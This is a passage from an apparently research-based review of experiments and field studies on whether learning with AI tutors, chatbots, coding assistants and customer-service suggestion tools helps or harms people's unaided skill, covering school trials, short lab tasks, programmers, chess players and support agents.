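A teacher's presence was not enough in Turkey, however. Pupils there practised in class, at set times and on set problems, but GPT Base users still copied answers. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, a research brief from Stanford SCALE, similarly concludes that human oversight makes students engage more with AI tutors but does not raise achievement. An AI tutor can also work without a teacher. In *StudentBench* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or none. The AI planned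 the lessons, taught by text and wrote the practice problems, and its students learned as much as those with a human tutor. However, these participants had joined a study and were given a session with a tutor, whereas most Tennessee pupils never started.

Instructors may matter more through what they ask students to do with the AI. At a university in Chile, encouraging students to use an AI course assistant did not improve their midterm results. Before the final exam, researchers showed some students how to use it to learn, for instance by having it check their assumptions and find mistakes in their reasoning. J-PAL's *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning* reports that these students scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the final, mainly on open questions. A smaller comparison at UMass Amherst found no effect of structured AI use on exam scores, but with sections of only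 29 and 28 students, it could easily have missed a gain of that size.

The largest university trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It covered 7,200 students over three semesters. The researchers encouraged instructors to build whatever AI tools they thought would help their own classes, and student learning improved. Recorded course activity and student satisfaction did not change. Maryland's instructors got a ready-made assistant that they could adjust, but few changed its main setting. The 19-university trial tested the instructors' designs and their involvement together, so it can't show which of the two produced the gain.

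### Does prior ability explain them?

Low prior ability might help to explain the small gains in the Tennessee trial, where every pupil was behind in mathematics. At Maryland, students whose parents did not go to university lost more than twice as much as other students. But family background is not a measure of ability, and Liu and colleagues found few other clear differences between groups.

In Bastani and Chung's trial, however, beginners gained most, and students at less selective schools gained more than those at elite ones. Similarly, Yao cites a study of chess players in which training with chess computers mostly helped lower-rated players.

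A chatbot that waits for questions may favour students who know what to ask, while software that picks the next problem or acts as an opponent may help those who don't. This guess would fit these results, but nobody has tested it directly. Differences in ability can't explain the Turkish result, because the experiment randomly assigned classes to each version of the tutor, giving the groups a similar mix of strong and weak pupils. At most, such differences help explain why one tool helps some pupils more than others.

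### New York City's restriction

In September 2026 New York City Public Schools announced a moratorium on pupils' use of generative AI for the 2026–27 school year. It covers 2-K, the city's programme for two-year-olds, through eighth grade, and high schools may make limited use of AI. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that the moratorium affects about 600,000 pupils and that Los Angeles blocked AI on school devices in every grade within hours.

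New York's rule covers all software in which pupils use generative AI (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026), so it bans answer-giving chatbots of the kind that did harm in Turkey, but also coaching tutors and teacher-led lessons like those in Sierra Leone. The case for caution is stronger for children below sixth grade, because none of the school trials described here included them. For pupils in grades 6 to 8, the evidence is more mixed, with small gains in Tennessee and larger ones in Sierra Leone.

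The city may also struggle to enforce the rule. Klein (2026) writes in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that a ban is very difficult in practice because companies keep adding AI to the digital tools that schools already use. New York previously banned ChatGPT from its schools at the start of 2023. According to the technology news site TechSpot, officials later reversed that ban after deciding that they had focused too heavily on the risks.

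## Short experiments on practising with AI and then working without it

School trials mix the effect of an AI tool with the effects of teachers, timetables and pupils who never open it. Short experiments, in which people practise for an hour or less and then take a test without AI, avoid most of this. Some have found that practising with AI hurt performance on the test and others that it helped, and the design of the tasks explains a good part of the difference.

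### Losses in fractions, reading and logic puzzles

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, report three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. This team did not run the Maryland trial. Two of the experiments used fractions. Participants did 11 or 12 practice problems, from simple sums such as 3/5 + 1/4 to calculations with several steps. The AI group had a chat assistant that would solve any practice problem on request. Their instructions said the assistant would be missing for some problems but not which ones. After the last practice problem it disappeared without further warning, and participants had to solve three more problems alone. The control group never had AI. Everyone received the same pay regardless of how many answers they got right.

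In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57 percent of the test problems and the control group solved 74 percent. Some of that gap may come from who stayed in the sample. The researchers did not test participants before introducing the assistant, so they could not screen both groups for basic skill on equal terms. Someone who can't add fractions will fail the early problems when working alone but get them right with an assistant. Excluding people who fail those problems removes weak participants from the control group but keeps them in the AI group, which lowers the AI group's test average relative to the control group's even if AI did no harm.

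In the second experiment, all 667 participants got three problems to solve before any help was available. The control group had a panel of worked fractions during practice, which was removed for the test so that both groups lost some help. The AI group solved 71 percent of the test problems and the control group 77 percent, a gap about a third as large as in the first experiment. People may still have dropped out of the two groups at different rates, so Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with only those who had solved all three opening problems, about 140 in each group. The AI group still did worse, solving 78 percent of the test problems compared with the control group's 85 percent.

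The groups still differed in their instructions, which urged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, but invited the AI group to ask for hints, answers or solutions as they liked. People with pen and paper already out would have had an advantage on the test.

A few minutes with a chatbot can hardly have erased what adults learned at school, so this is probably not deskilling. The control group had just solved a series of similar problems by themselves, which is good preparation for three more. The AI group had practised less and may also have tried less hard.

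The researchers measured persistence by the share of test problems each person skipped, since skipping carried no penalty. In the second fraction experiment, the AI group skipped slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among people who had solved all the opening problems, the skip rate was 7 percent in the AI group and 5 percent in the comparison group. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about half of such experiments.

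The third experiment, on reading, gave clearer evidence. Its 201 participants answered five questions about pairs of short texts, with or without GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, and then three more without help. The AI group answered 76 percent of the final questions correctly, compared with 89 percent for the control group. The AI group also skipped 8 percent of these questions, compared with 1 percent for the control group, so skipping could account for about half of the gap in correct answers. AI may therefore have made people give up sooner on the reading questions. On fractions, most of the gap came from wrong answers.

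Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder afterwards. The experiments did not test this explanation.

In the second fraction experiment, people who asked the assistant directly for answers did worse on the final test than everyone else and fell below their own opening score. This does not show that asking for hints would have protected them, because participants chose how to use the assistant, and someone in a hurry might both ask for answers and rush the test. Comparing people with their own earlier score does not remove this problem. The two tests also were not equally hard, since two of the three final problems needed several steps and none of the opening ones did. The Turkish school trial is better evidence on this point because it randomly assigned which classes got the tutor that gave answers.

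*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) varied the price of help. The 124 participants were given puzzles in which they had to put six objects in order using five logical clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then spent 20 minutes in which some could press a button for help, then worked alone again. The "AI" was a simulation that always revealed the correct position of one randomly chosen object. Each solved puzzle earned one point, which counted towards a cash bonus. A request for help cost 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another, while a third group had no button.

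People in the cheap-help group made 6.67 requests on average, while those in the expensive-help group made 3.33. This suggests that lower prices encourage use, but the statistical evidence is weak because individuals varied widely. Of the 82 people who had the button, 33 never pressed it.

Participants tended to get better at the puzzles, so the question is whether help slowed their improvement. In the final phase, all three groups placed objects equally accurately, but the cheap-help group took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for the expensive-help group and 92 for the group without AI. Participants improved more if they had spent more of the middle phase thinking before asking for help or without asking at all. The number of requests did not predict improvement after controlling for initial ability. Wu and colleagues treat the link between independent thinking and improvement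 only as an association, because participants chose how long to think.

### Gains in cover letters and in learning a new topic

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, found the opposite with writing. In their main experiment, 2,238 people rewrote a bad cover letter and then had a short lesson on five principles of clear professional writing, such as using fewer words and making the text easy to navigate. They were then randomly assigned to practise on a second letter with an AI tool, practise alone or not practise. The tool instantly rewrote the letter using the five principles. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI, with money at stake, and most did so again a day later.

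During practice, letters written with the AI tool were about one SD better than those written alone. People who practised with the tool made only about a quarter as many keystrokes as people who practised alone, but they scored 0.38 SD higher on the test without AI and 0.41 SD higher a day later.

A later experiment with 2,003 people helps to explain this result. Some participants did not practise but only looked at a letter that the AI had rewritten. They did as well on the test as people who had practised with the tool, and 0.37 SD better than those who had practised alone. The benefit therefore came from seeing a good example, and editing the AI's text added nothing measurable.

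In the main experiment, people who had practised alone did no better a day later than people who had not practised, so those who practised with the AI tool instead gave up little benefit. But the tool also did better than stronger help in another experiment, in which 49 professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience corrected participants' letters and commented on them. People who had practised with the tool scored 0.20 SD higher on the test than those who had worked with an editor's corrections.

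The scores need some caution because another AI model, GPT-4o, rated the letters on the same five principles that the tool applied, so a person could score well by imitating the tool's style. GPT-4o's ratings agreed fairly well with those of human raters, but the advantage was smaller when people chose which of two applicants to interview. They picked letters by those who had practised with AI 54 percent of the time and letters by those who had practised alone 50 percent of the time. There was no difference between the AI group and the editors' group.

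In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) or any other AI tool, while the others could use the web but not AI. Everyone then answered five questions without help. In a surprise follow-up about a week later, they took a ten-question test and wrote a new essay, again without AI.

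Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher on the immediate test than the other group, which averaged 56.3 percent. After a week the gap was 3.9 points (0.21 SD). This lasting gain is less certain than the immediate one, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance in about 7 of 100 experiments if AI made no difference. The essays the AI group wrote a week later were also rated higher, with similar uncertainty.

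Both groups worked for about the same time, but students allowed to use AI spent 5.3 percentage points less of it writing and 4.4 points more reading and searching. That is a shift of less than two minutes in a session of about 33 minutes, so extra reading time alone is unlikely to explain the whole gain. According to the conversation logs, 56 percent of the students allowed to use AI had it explain concepts, which may have made their reading more productive.

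Cheating explains some of the immediate gain. In an earlier version of the paper, from July 2026, Contractor and Reyes reported that about one in twenty students in the group without AI and about one in six in the group with it had admitted breaking the rules on the first test or been caught by a supervisor. In the October version, they estimate that violations account for about a fifth of the immediate gain. When they left out everyone who admitted cheating, the gain fell from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Neither supervisors nor students reported any violations on the later test.

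### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What the AI supplied | Reward for test results | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second fraction experiment | Answers, hints or solutions on request | None | 71% solved, against 77%, immediately |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | Answers, hints or explanations on request | None | 76% correct, against 89%, immediately |
| Wu and colleagues, puzzles | The position of one object per request | Cash bonus | Equal accuracy, but slower after cheap help, minutes later |
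| Lira and colleagues, cover letters | A finished letter | Cash bonus | 0.38 SD better immediately, 0.41 SD a day later |
| Contractor and Reyes, new topic | Explanations, summaries and drafts | Lottery tickets | 0.28 SD better immediately, 0.21 SD a week later |

Lira and colleagues and Contractor and Reyes found gains on the same day as well as later, so the delay before the test doesn't explain why Liu and colleagues found losses. Liu and colleagues tested people only right after removing the assistant, so nobody knows whether the losses would have lasted until the next day.

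A better explanation is what people practised when they had no AI. The fraction problems in practice closely resembled those on the test, and one of the three test problems had already appeared in practice. People whose assistant solved the practice problems therefore missed the most useful preparation. At Middlebury, AI could do some of the drafting, but the test covered facts and concepts, which students learn mainly by reading. Students can also learn by writing an essay, but the average student seems to have gained more from AI's explanations than they lost by writing less.

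The cover letters fit this account less neatly, because the tool did what the test later required. The tasks also differed in how much a person could learn from looking at the result. Participants could see the short sentences and clear layout of a good letter, and they had just learned what to look for. Seeing that the answer to a fraction problem is 11/20, or where one object goes in a puzzle, doesn't show how to work it out. Lira and colleagues make the same point about mathematics and programming.

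A chatbot can also show every step of a calculation, which makes its answer a worked example, a solved problem that learners study before trying their own. Decades of research support this method. However, *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (2026) cites a review of programming exercises in which the benefit depended strongly on how students engaged with the example, for instance by tracing or explaining it. In *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (2026), students who studied worked examples did not learn significantly more in the short term than those who used the ordinary lecture script.

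Incentives may affect whether people bother to study an example. The letter writers knew that a paid test without AI would follow, so they had a reason to learn from the tool's version. The people doing fractions earned the same even if they copied every answer. Lira and colleagues suspect that the letter writers' gains would shrink where people face time pressure or rewards for immediate results. But rewards aren't always enough, since the puzzle participants could earn a bonus in the final phase and the cheap-help group was still slower. None of these experiments randomly varied the reward for the test, so they can't show how much it mattered.

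At Middlebury, the few students who had AI do the work submitted much better essays than students without AI, but that advantage was gone a week later. Students who used AI mainly for explanations kept most of their gain on the test. As *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out, this comparison is also between students who chose how to use AI. It is fragile too, because the size of the groups depended on who sorted the students. In the July version, a language model read the conversations and put 32 percent of AI users in the group that had AI do the work. In the October version, a research assistant put 9 percent in that group, or about seven students.

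Experiments that randomly steer people towards one kind of help are more informative. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments comparing different ways of using the same AI tool, for instance by withholding answers or requiring notes. In four, steering people towards doing more of the thinking raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two, a tutor with built-in guidance did no better than ChatGPT, and written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but did not improve their exam results.

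Some experiments find no clear effect in either direction. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game better with AI but had no reliable advantage when they later played without it. Those who did best with AI tended to do worse alone, so their assisted results were a poor measure of their own ability.

Across 14 other experiments that Contractor and Reyes compared, AI raised later scores without AI by 0.19 SD on average, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29, so the losses in fractions and reading are not typical of such experiments. But the Middlebury experiment kept study time almost constant, whereas students at home can use AI to finish sooner. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which AI harmed exam scores mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. Those who took as long as classmates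 without AI scored the same as them. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), based on millions of interactions with a commercial learning platform, likewise links generative AI to students spending less time on mathematics problems and learning less from them.

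## Programmers who learn with a coding assistant

Programmers keep learning throughout their careers because new projects often need tools they have never used. Often the tool is a library, a package of ready-made code that other programs can call. Programmers usually learn a library by using it for a real task, so they may not learn it if an assistant does the task for them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomized trial for Anthropic, an AI company that sells its own coding assistant.

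### An hour with an unfamiliar library

The 52 participants, mostly professional or freelance programmers, had written Python code at least once a week for over a year. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several jobs at once, such as fetching many records without waiting for each one. They had at most 35 minutes for two tasks. In one they wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran, and in the other they fetched records and handled missing ones.

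Everyone got written instructions and could search the web. Half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and would write a full solution on request. The researchers asked everyone to work as fast as they could and told them that a quiz would follow. The quiz had 14 questions on finding bugs, reading code and explaining how Trio works, and participants could not use AI.

The quiz results are a small-scale example of never-skilling. The AI group averaged 50 percent, and the group without AI averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect was 0.74 SD, so an average person in the AI group would have scored higher than only about 23 percent of the other group.

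People with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance. The averages understate the saving, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster, but several people without AI got stuck on ordinary Python details such as formatting text. Shen and Tamkin added hints on those details for the main experiment, and the time difference shrank.

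The researchers think the group without AI learned more because it had more errors to fix. The typical participant ran into three errors in the group without AI and one in the group with it. Some of these errors, such as forgetting the keyword that makes Python wait for a function to finish, involve the same ideas that the quiz tested. The groups' scores differed most on the debugging questions. These results fit the research on desirable difficulties, but the researchers did not vary the number of errors, so they can't be sure that errors caused the difference in learning.

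### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people in the AI group by how they used the assistant.

| What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Asked it again and again to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
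| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and took slightly less time, so the assistant seems to have neither helped nor harmed their learning. Those who kept asking it to fix their code spent the longest on the tasks and learned the least. People who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it in.

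The comparisons in this table are only descriptive, not a basis for advice, because here too participants chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already understood similar libraries could ask good questions about concepts and would also do well on the quiz. The highest score comes from two people. Anthropic says the analysis does not show that the way people used the assistant caused their scores.

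### Objections to the experiment

Participants took the quiz minutes after the tasks, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may not predict long-term skill. The gap could close when people use Trio a second time, or grow if they hand the work to the assistant every time. The participants also earned a flat fee of $150 and had instructions to hurry, whereas an employee who will depend on a library for a year has more reason to understand it. But Shen and Tamkin point out that junior programmers face deadlines at work too. The results may therefore apply mainly to learning under time pressure.

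Another objection is that the quiz had no code-writing questions. Shen and Tamkin left them out because small syntax errors would have distorted the scores, and because they expect writing code by hand to matter less as AI does more of it. That is reasonable for people who will mainly review code, but the trial therefore did not measure unassisted performance on the task participants had practised. The AI group might have done better or worse on that task than on the quiz.

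The assistant was also older and more limited than today's tools. It answered questions in a chat window, while current coding agents edit files and run programs themselves. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more because they leave people with even less to do. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested something close to this prediction with 54 computer science students, who built a game like noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Half were randomly assigned an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that explained syntax and offered snippets of at most five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

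The students with the agent built a more complete game in less time. They then answered 12 questions about their own code without seeing most of it, and scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower than the chatbot group. Nobody had told either group to expect questions. The agent group could accept or reject each edit and read a summary of what the agent had done, but this did not make up for not writing the code.

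In the final task, all the students had 20 minutes to add features to their own game, such as a reset button, with only the syntax chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better because they started from a better game. After Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent users did worse. That adjustment is shaky because a student who got the game working with little help was probably a stronger programmer than one whose agent got it working, and a short background quiz captures only part of that difference. The lower comprehension scores are a firmer result, but both tools ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and the experiment measured whether students understood one program, not whether they had learned to program.

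Shen and Tamkin worry about understanding because people have to check what AI writes. A reviewer who cannot read code or trace a bug may approve a program that fails later, and debugging is where the AI group fell furthest behind. Their argument holds only if people keep checking AI's code and that checking requires the kind of knowledge the quiz tested. An experienced programmer can catch many faults by running tests, without detailed knowledge of the library. As AI tools get better at testing their own work, firms may also decide that human checks are no longer worth the cost. The case of the Finnish accountants is a warning against deciding this too early, since their software worked well for years and they could not tell what was missing once the software was gone. Even a firm that has cut junior hiring will need some of its remaining juniors to become the seniors who do the checking.

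### Years of practice on Codeforces

An hour-long experiment can't show how skill builds up over years. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers solve practice puzzles and compete in contests several times a week, from 2018 to 2025. The site marks submitted programs automatically and gives users a rating, much like a chess rating, based on their contest results. Users are unsupervised, so they can practise with or without AI.

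Yao linked some of these users to two elite competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams of three, and the International Olympiad in Informatics, for school pupils competing individually. Entrants to both must qualify through earlier rounds. Both hold supervised finals in person, without personal devices or outside help, so finalists cannot use AI.

Codeforces records what people submit and when, but not which tools they used, so Yao has to infer AI use. A programmer working without AI typically submits a program, learns that it has failed, looks for the bug and tries again. A program written by AI often passes the first time, and if it fails, the person who submitted it may struggle to fix code they did not write. Yao's measure of AI-style practice therefore rises when a user solves more problems on the first attempt, needs fewer attempts per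 solved problem and makes fewer new attempts within 30 minutes of a failure.

A careful programmer who tests everything before submitting would leave the same traces. Yao checked whether the measure simply reflects skill and found that, before AI tools arrived, higher-rated users scored slightly lower on it. Other checks give the measure less support. People who joined after June 2021, when the coding assistant GitHub Copilot appeared, shifted towards AI-style practice compared with those who joined before 2019. But practice did not change abruptly when ChatGPT came out, and the difference was largest on fairly hard problems, where AI was weak, and absent on the easiest ones. Yao concludes that AI alone does not explain the shift.

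Among 5,283 active users outside the elite contests, those whose practice looked more AI-like after ChatGPT's release improved more slowly. Each additional standard deviation on the measure was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, compared with an average gain of 300 points. Among 1,407 users who had reached an elite contest, the difference was about 4 points and could well have been chance. The association came mostly from users who had joined since Copilot's release. For those outside the elite contests, the shortfall was about 34 points, while for users who had joined before 2019 it was too small to distinguish from zero. This pattern is what one would expect if the measure does pick up AI use.

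A smaller gain means people learned more slowly, not that they lost skill. The ratings are also an uncertain measure of how well people program without AI. Codeforces had no rule against AI in its contests until September 2024, and it cannot enforce the current one. Ratings are relative, so an honest user can fall behind because others cheat.

### AI that replaces practice and AI that supports it

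The ICPC results don't have that problem, and they go in the opposite direction. Among contestants who joined Codeforces after Copilot's release, those whose practice had shifted further towards the AI-like pattern were on teams that solved more problems. Each additional standard deviation of this shift was associated with about 0.16 more problems solved than the trend for pre-2019 entrants would predict, against an average of 4.8. The evidence is thin. It rests on 67 contestants from the newer group, who share their scores with teammates. Their trend alone narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The comparison with earlier entrants is significant, but not under the strictest method Yao tried.

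Yao explains both results with two ways of using the same tool. In one, the AI does the exercise and the learner skips the practice. In the other, the AI explains, hints or checks while the learner still does the work. The programs that learners hand in can look identical. A simple equation expresses the idea:

z = L(e, a)

Here z is a person's skill without AI, e is the effort they put into practice and a is how much they use AI. Yao assumes that AI makes each hour of real effort more productive, but that no amount of AI builds skill in someone who makes no effort, so L(0, a) = 0. A heavy user of AI could then end up with more skill than a light user or with no skill, depending on their effort.

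The assumption about zero effort looks too strong for writing, since people in the cover-letter experiments learned just from reading a letter that AI had rewritten. Reading a good example could count as effort, but then "effort" would no longer mean doing the exercise.

If Yao is right, the qualifying rounds remove people who let AI do their practice, because those people cannot solve the problems alone. Suppose 100 students use AI heavily, 90 to get answers and 10 to get explanations. If only the 10 qualify, a study of finalists will miss the other 90 and find that heavy AI users do well. The positive result at ICPC is therefore no evidence that an ordinary student would gain by practising in an AI-like way. Selection may not be the only explanation for the result. Students who expect an exam without AI may practise differently from the start, and university teams also have coaches and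 set problems. Yao's data cannot separate these explanations.

The results also depend on who stayed active. Of the users linked to the elite contests, 43 percent dropped out of the sample because they had stopped practising regularly on Codeforces, compared with 34 percent of the others. When Yao loosened the activity requirement to include more people, AI-style practice was associated with smaller rating gains among elite contestants as well. The contrast between the two groups is suggestive at best, but it adds to the experiment with Trio a reason to be wary of studying only successful people.

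### Chess players who trained against computers

Yao's closest precedent is chess, where people have long practised with machines and then competed without them. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977, but players in the Soviet Union had almost no access to them until 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) uses this delay to compare about 20,000 tournament players between 1970 and 2000. The two groups' ratings followed similar trends before 1977. Western players then pulled ahead, and the difference disappeared after 1989.

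Access to chess computers raised ratings by about 11 points, which made a player about 3 percent more likely to beat a formerly equal opponent. This was a one-time gain, not the yearly gain that Yao describes. The benefit for people who trained with the computers was probably larger, because Gaessler and Piezunka knew which region players lived in but not who owned a computer. Players gained only if the best computer on sale was stronger than they were. Players in countries with few chess events gained most, which suggests that the computers made up for a lack of human partners.

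Even the best Go players can learn from a program that plays better than they do. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) examined 749,190 moves by professionals before and after the release of a program that had beaten the strongest of them. Their moves improved, most of all early in the game, and came closer to the program's suggestions. Some of that may be memorized openings, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes in how professionals trained.

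A chat assistant can explain an idea and leave the code to the programmer, or it can write the code. The difference is like that between playing chess against a computer and letting the computer choose the moves. Someone playing against the computer has to find their own moves, and a bad one can lose them the game. If the computer chooses for them, they don't practice finding moves, which is the skill they were trying to learn. The programmers without AI in the Trio experiment had something like an opponent, since Python rejected their faulty code and they had to work out why.

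Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested this difference directly with more than 200 members of chess clubs over 12 weeks. According to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, everyone played against a chess program set to their own level. At important moments, players got an alert that a best move existed, but not what it was, and after moving they learned whether they had found it. Half of the players, chosen at random, also had a button that showed the best move whenever they asked. The players with only the alerts improved by 64 percent, and those who also had the button improved by 30 percent.

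Hamsa Bastani explains in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* that the players used the button sparingly at first, but by the end they pressed it every three or four moves. They knew the risk. One said, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." The gap was still there in tests some weeks after the training, whereas the programming quiz was given immediately and couldn't show whether its gap would last. Some of the chess gap may come from less practice, because the players with the button also completed fewer training games. Both groups improved, so the button slowed learning but didn't stop it.

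Gaessler and Piezunka found that players with access to chess computers for training were worse at exploiting an opponent's blunders, presumably because the computers seldom made any. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 players on an online platform and found that AI feedback on failures improved later play, while feedback on successes made it worse. Players were much more likely to ask for feedback after a success.

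Chess players also have a reason to practise unaided that most programmers lack, because tournaments forbid computers. Programmers can usually use the assistant at work, and may find out how much they have learned only when they have to judge code it got wrong.

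## Customer-service agents who learn from AI suggestions

The best-known evidence that AI can teach people while they work comes from the records of crashes at an American software company, where the AI assistant sometimes failed during working hours. Most employers leave their assistant switched on, so nobody finds out what their staff could do without it.

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who gave technical support by text chat to small businesses in the United States. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines. The average chat lasted about 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what was wrong. Mainly between autumn 2020 and winter 2021, the company gave some of the agents an AI assistant that followed each chat and suggested replies. Agents could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

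The company introduced the assistant gradually, because only two trainers ran the introductory sessions and it had paid for a limited number of users. Agents on the same team therefore started in different months. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the change in agents' results after they got the assistant with the change over the same months among agents who didn't have it. Managers chose who started first, and the agents they chose were already resolving 2.0 issues an hour, against 1.7 for those who never got the assistant. The method accounts for steady differences like this one, but its results would be biased if managers picked people who were about to improve. A randomized pilot with about 50 agents in August 2020 found similar gains, but the researchers had no data on its control group and used other agents for comparison.

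With the assistant, agents resolved about 0.30 more issues an hour, a gain of 15 percent. They finished chats sooner and handled more of them at once, while customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved hardly changed. The least skilled fifth of agents gained 36 percent, while the most skilled fifth had no measurable gain overall and their customers were slightly less satisfied. New agents who had the assistant from the start resolved 2.5 issues an hour after two months, a level that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

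### How the assistant passes on what good agents do

All these figures measure how agents performed while using the assistant. Novices may have been learning the job quickly, or they may only have been sending good replies that the software had written. The assistant's design makes both possible.

1. The company had records of past chats, including how long each one took and whether the agent solved the problem.
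2. The firm that made the assistant trained a language model on these records and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Good agents tend, for example, to ask more questions before they offer a solution.
3. The training made the model more likely to produce the kinds of replies that appear in successful chats. Nobody had to write down what the best agents were doing, and some of them could probably not have explained it.
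4. When a customer described a problem, the assistant showed the agent a suggested reply or a link to the company's technical documents.
5. The agent used the suggestion or wrote something else, and then saw how the customer responded.

Novices could therefore learn the methods of experts they had never met. Before, they had learned mainly from a weekly meeting with a manager, who could review only a few of their chats and often just told them to work faster.

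The assistant could pass on only what some agents already knew. It made no suggestion when it had too few past chats on a topic. It saved the most time on moderately rare problems. These came up often enough in the records for the model to handle, but a single agent seldom saw them.

The assistant ran on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test of the same kind of tool at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. It was a randomized trial in early 2024 with 5,940 agents who had been in the job for less than a year. Access to the tool shortened chats by only about 1 percent and slightly raised customers' ratings. Weaker agents again gained most. The top fifth of agents received lower ratings than before, and more of their customers came back with the same problem.

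Current systems can also hold the conversation themselves. In August 2024 Alibaba tested one that handled some standard chats while a worker watched and took over if needed. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* that customers gave these chats much lower ratings. Workers made less effort when they took over because a customer was upset than when they took over because the AI could not solve a technical problem. Someone who mostly watches gets less practice in choosing a reply and seeing its effect, so the findings on the 2020 assistant may not apply to these systems. Wang and colleagues suggest that staff who only supervise could lose skills over time, but their 17-day trial did not test this.

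### What happened when the assistant failed

*Borrowed expertise* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, attributes the gains in customer service to information retrieval. In this account, the software finds what experts know and gives it to novices, who do not become experts themselves. If this were the full explanation, novices should return to their old speed whenever the assistant stopped working.

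The assistant's outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. One began on 10 September 2020, when an engineer's test overloaded the system. Because neither agents nor managers chose when to work without the tool, studying outages is closer to an experiment than comparing users with people who prefer not to use AI.

During outages of the AI assistant, agents' chats were still about 15 to 25 percent shorter than before they had it. After one month with the assistant, agents were hardly faster during outages than before they had it, but after three months they were clearly faster. Agents who had followed its suggestions closely in their first month worked faster during outages, while those who had mostly ignored them did not. This pattern is consistent with agents learning by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers react.

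But the researchers could measure only how long each chat took during an outage, not whether the agent solved the problem. Ni and colleagues found that chats at Alibaba were faster without any fall in repeat contacts, so a faster chat doesn't necessarily mean a better solution. The American agents may have learned to diagnose problems better, or merely to end chats sooner.

The effect is also suspiciously large. When the assistant was working, chats were only 10 to 15 percent shorter than before, so the results, taken literally, mean that agents worked faster during outages than with the assistant. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and customers may have brought different problems during those hours.

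Agents weren't randomly assigned to follow the suggestions, and those who did may have been keener to improve. The outages were also short, so most agents had probably used the assistant earlier that week. An outage of a few hours can't show how much an agent would remember after six months without the tool. The Norwegian endoscopists, by contrast, worked without their software for a whole phase of the trial. The published outage results also aren't split by skill, so they can't show whether the best agents had lost any.

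Brynjolfsson and colleagues also measured how similar agents' messages were in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is identical. The average similarity between the least and most skilled agents' messages was 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it. The least skilled agents' writing changed more, so they seem to have moved towards the most skilled. But agents with the assistant wrote their messages with its suggestions on screen, and pasting in an expert's phrases would raise the score just as much as learning them. The shift supports the account of how the assistant spreads good practice, but adds little to the evidence for lasting skill.

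In their 2023 working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that the assistant "may lead to worker learning", while in the later version they describe the learning as durable. The earlier wording fits the evidence better. The agents probably learned something, most likely how to run a routine chat efficiently, and there is no sign that the typical agent became slower without the tool.

### Recruiters and consultants

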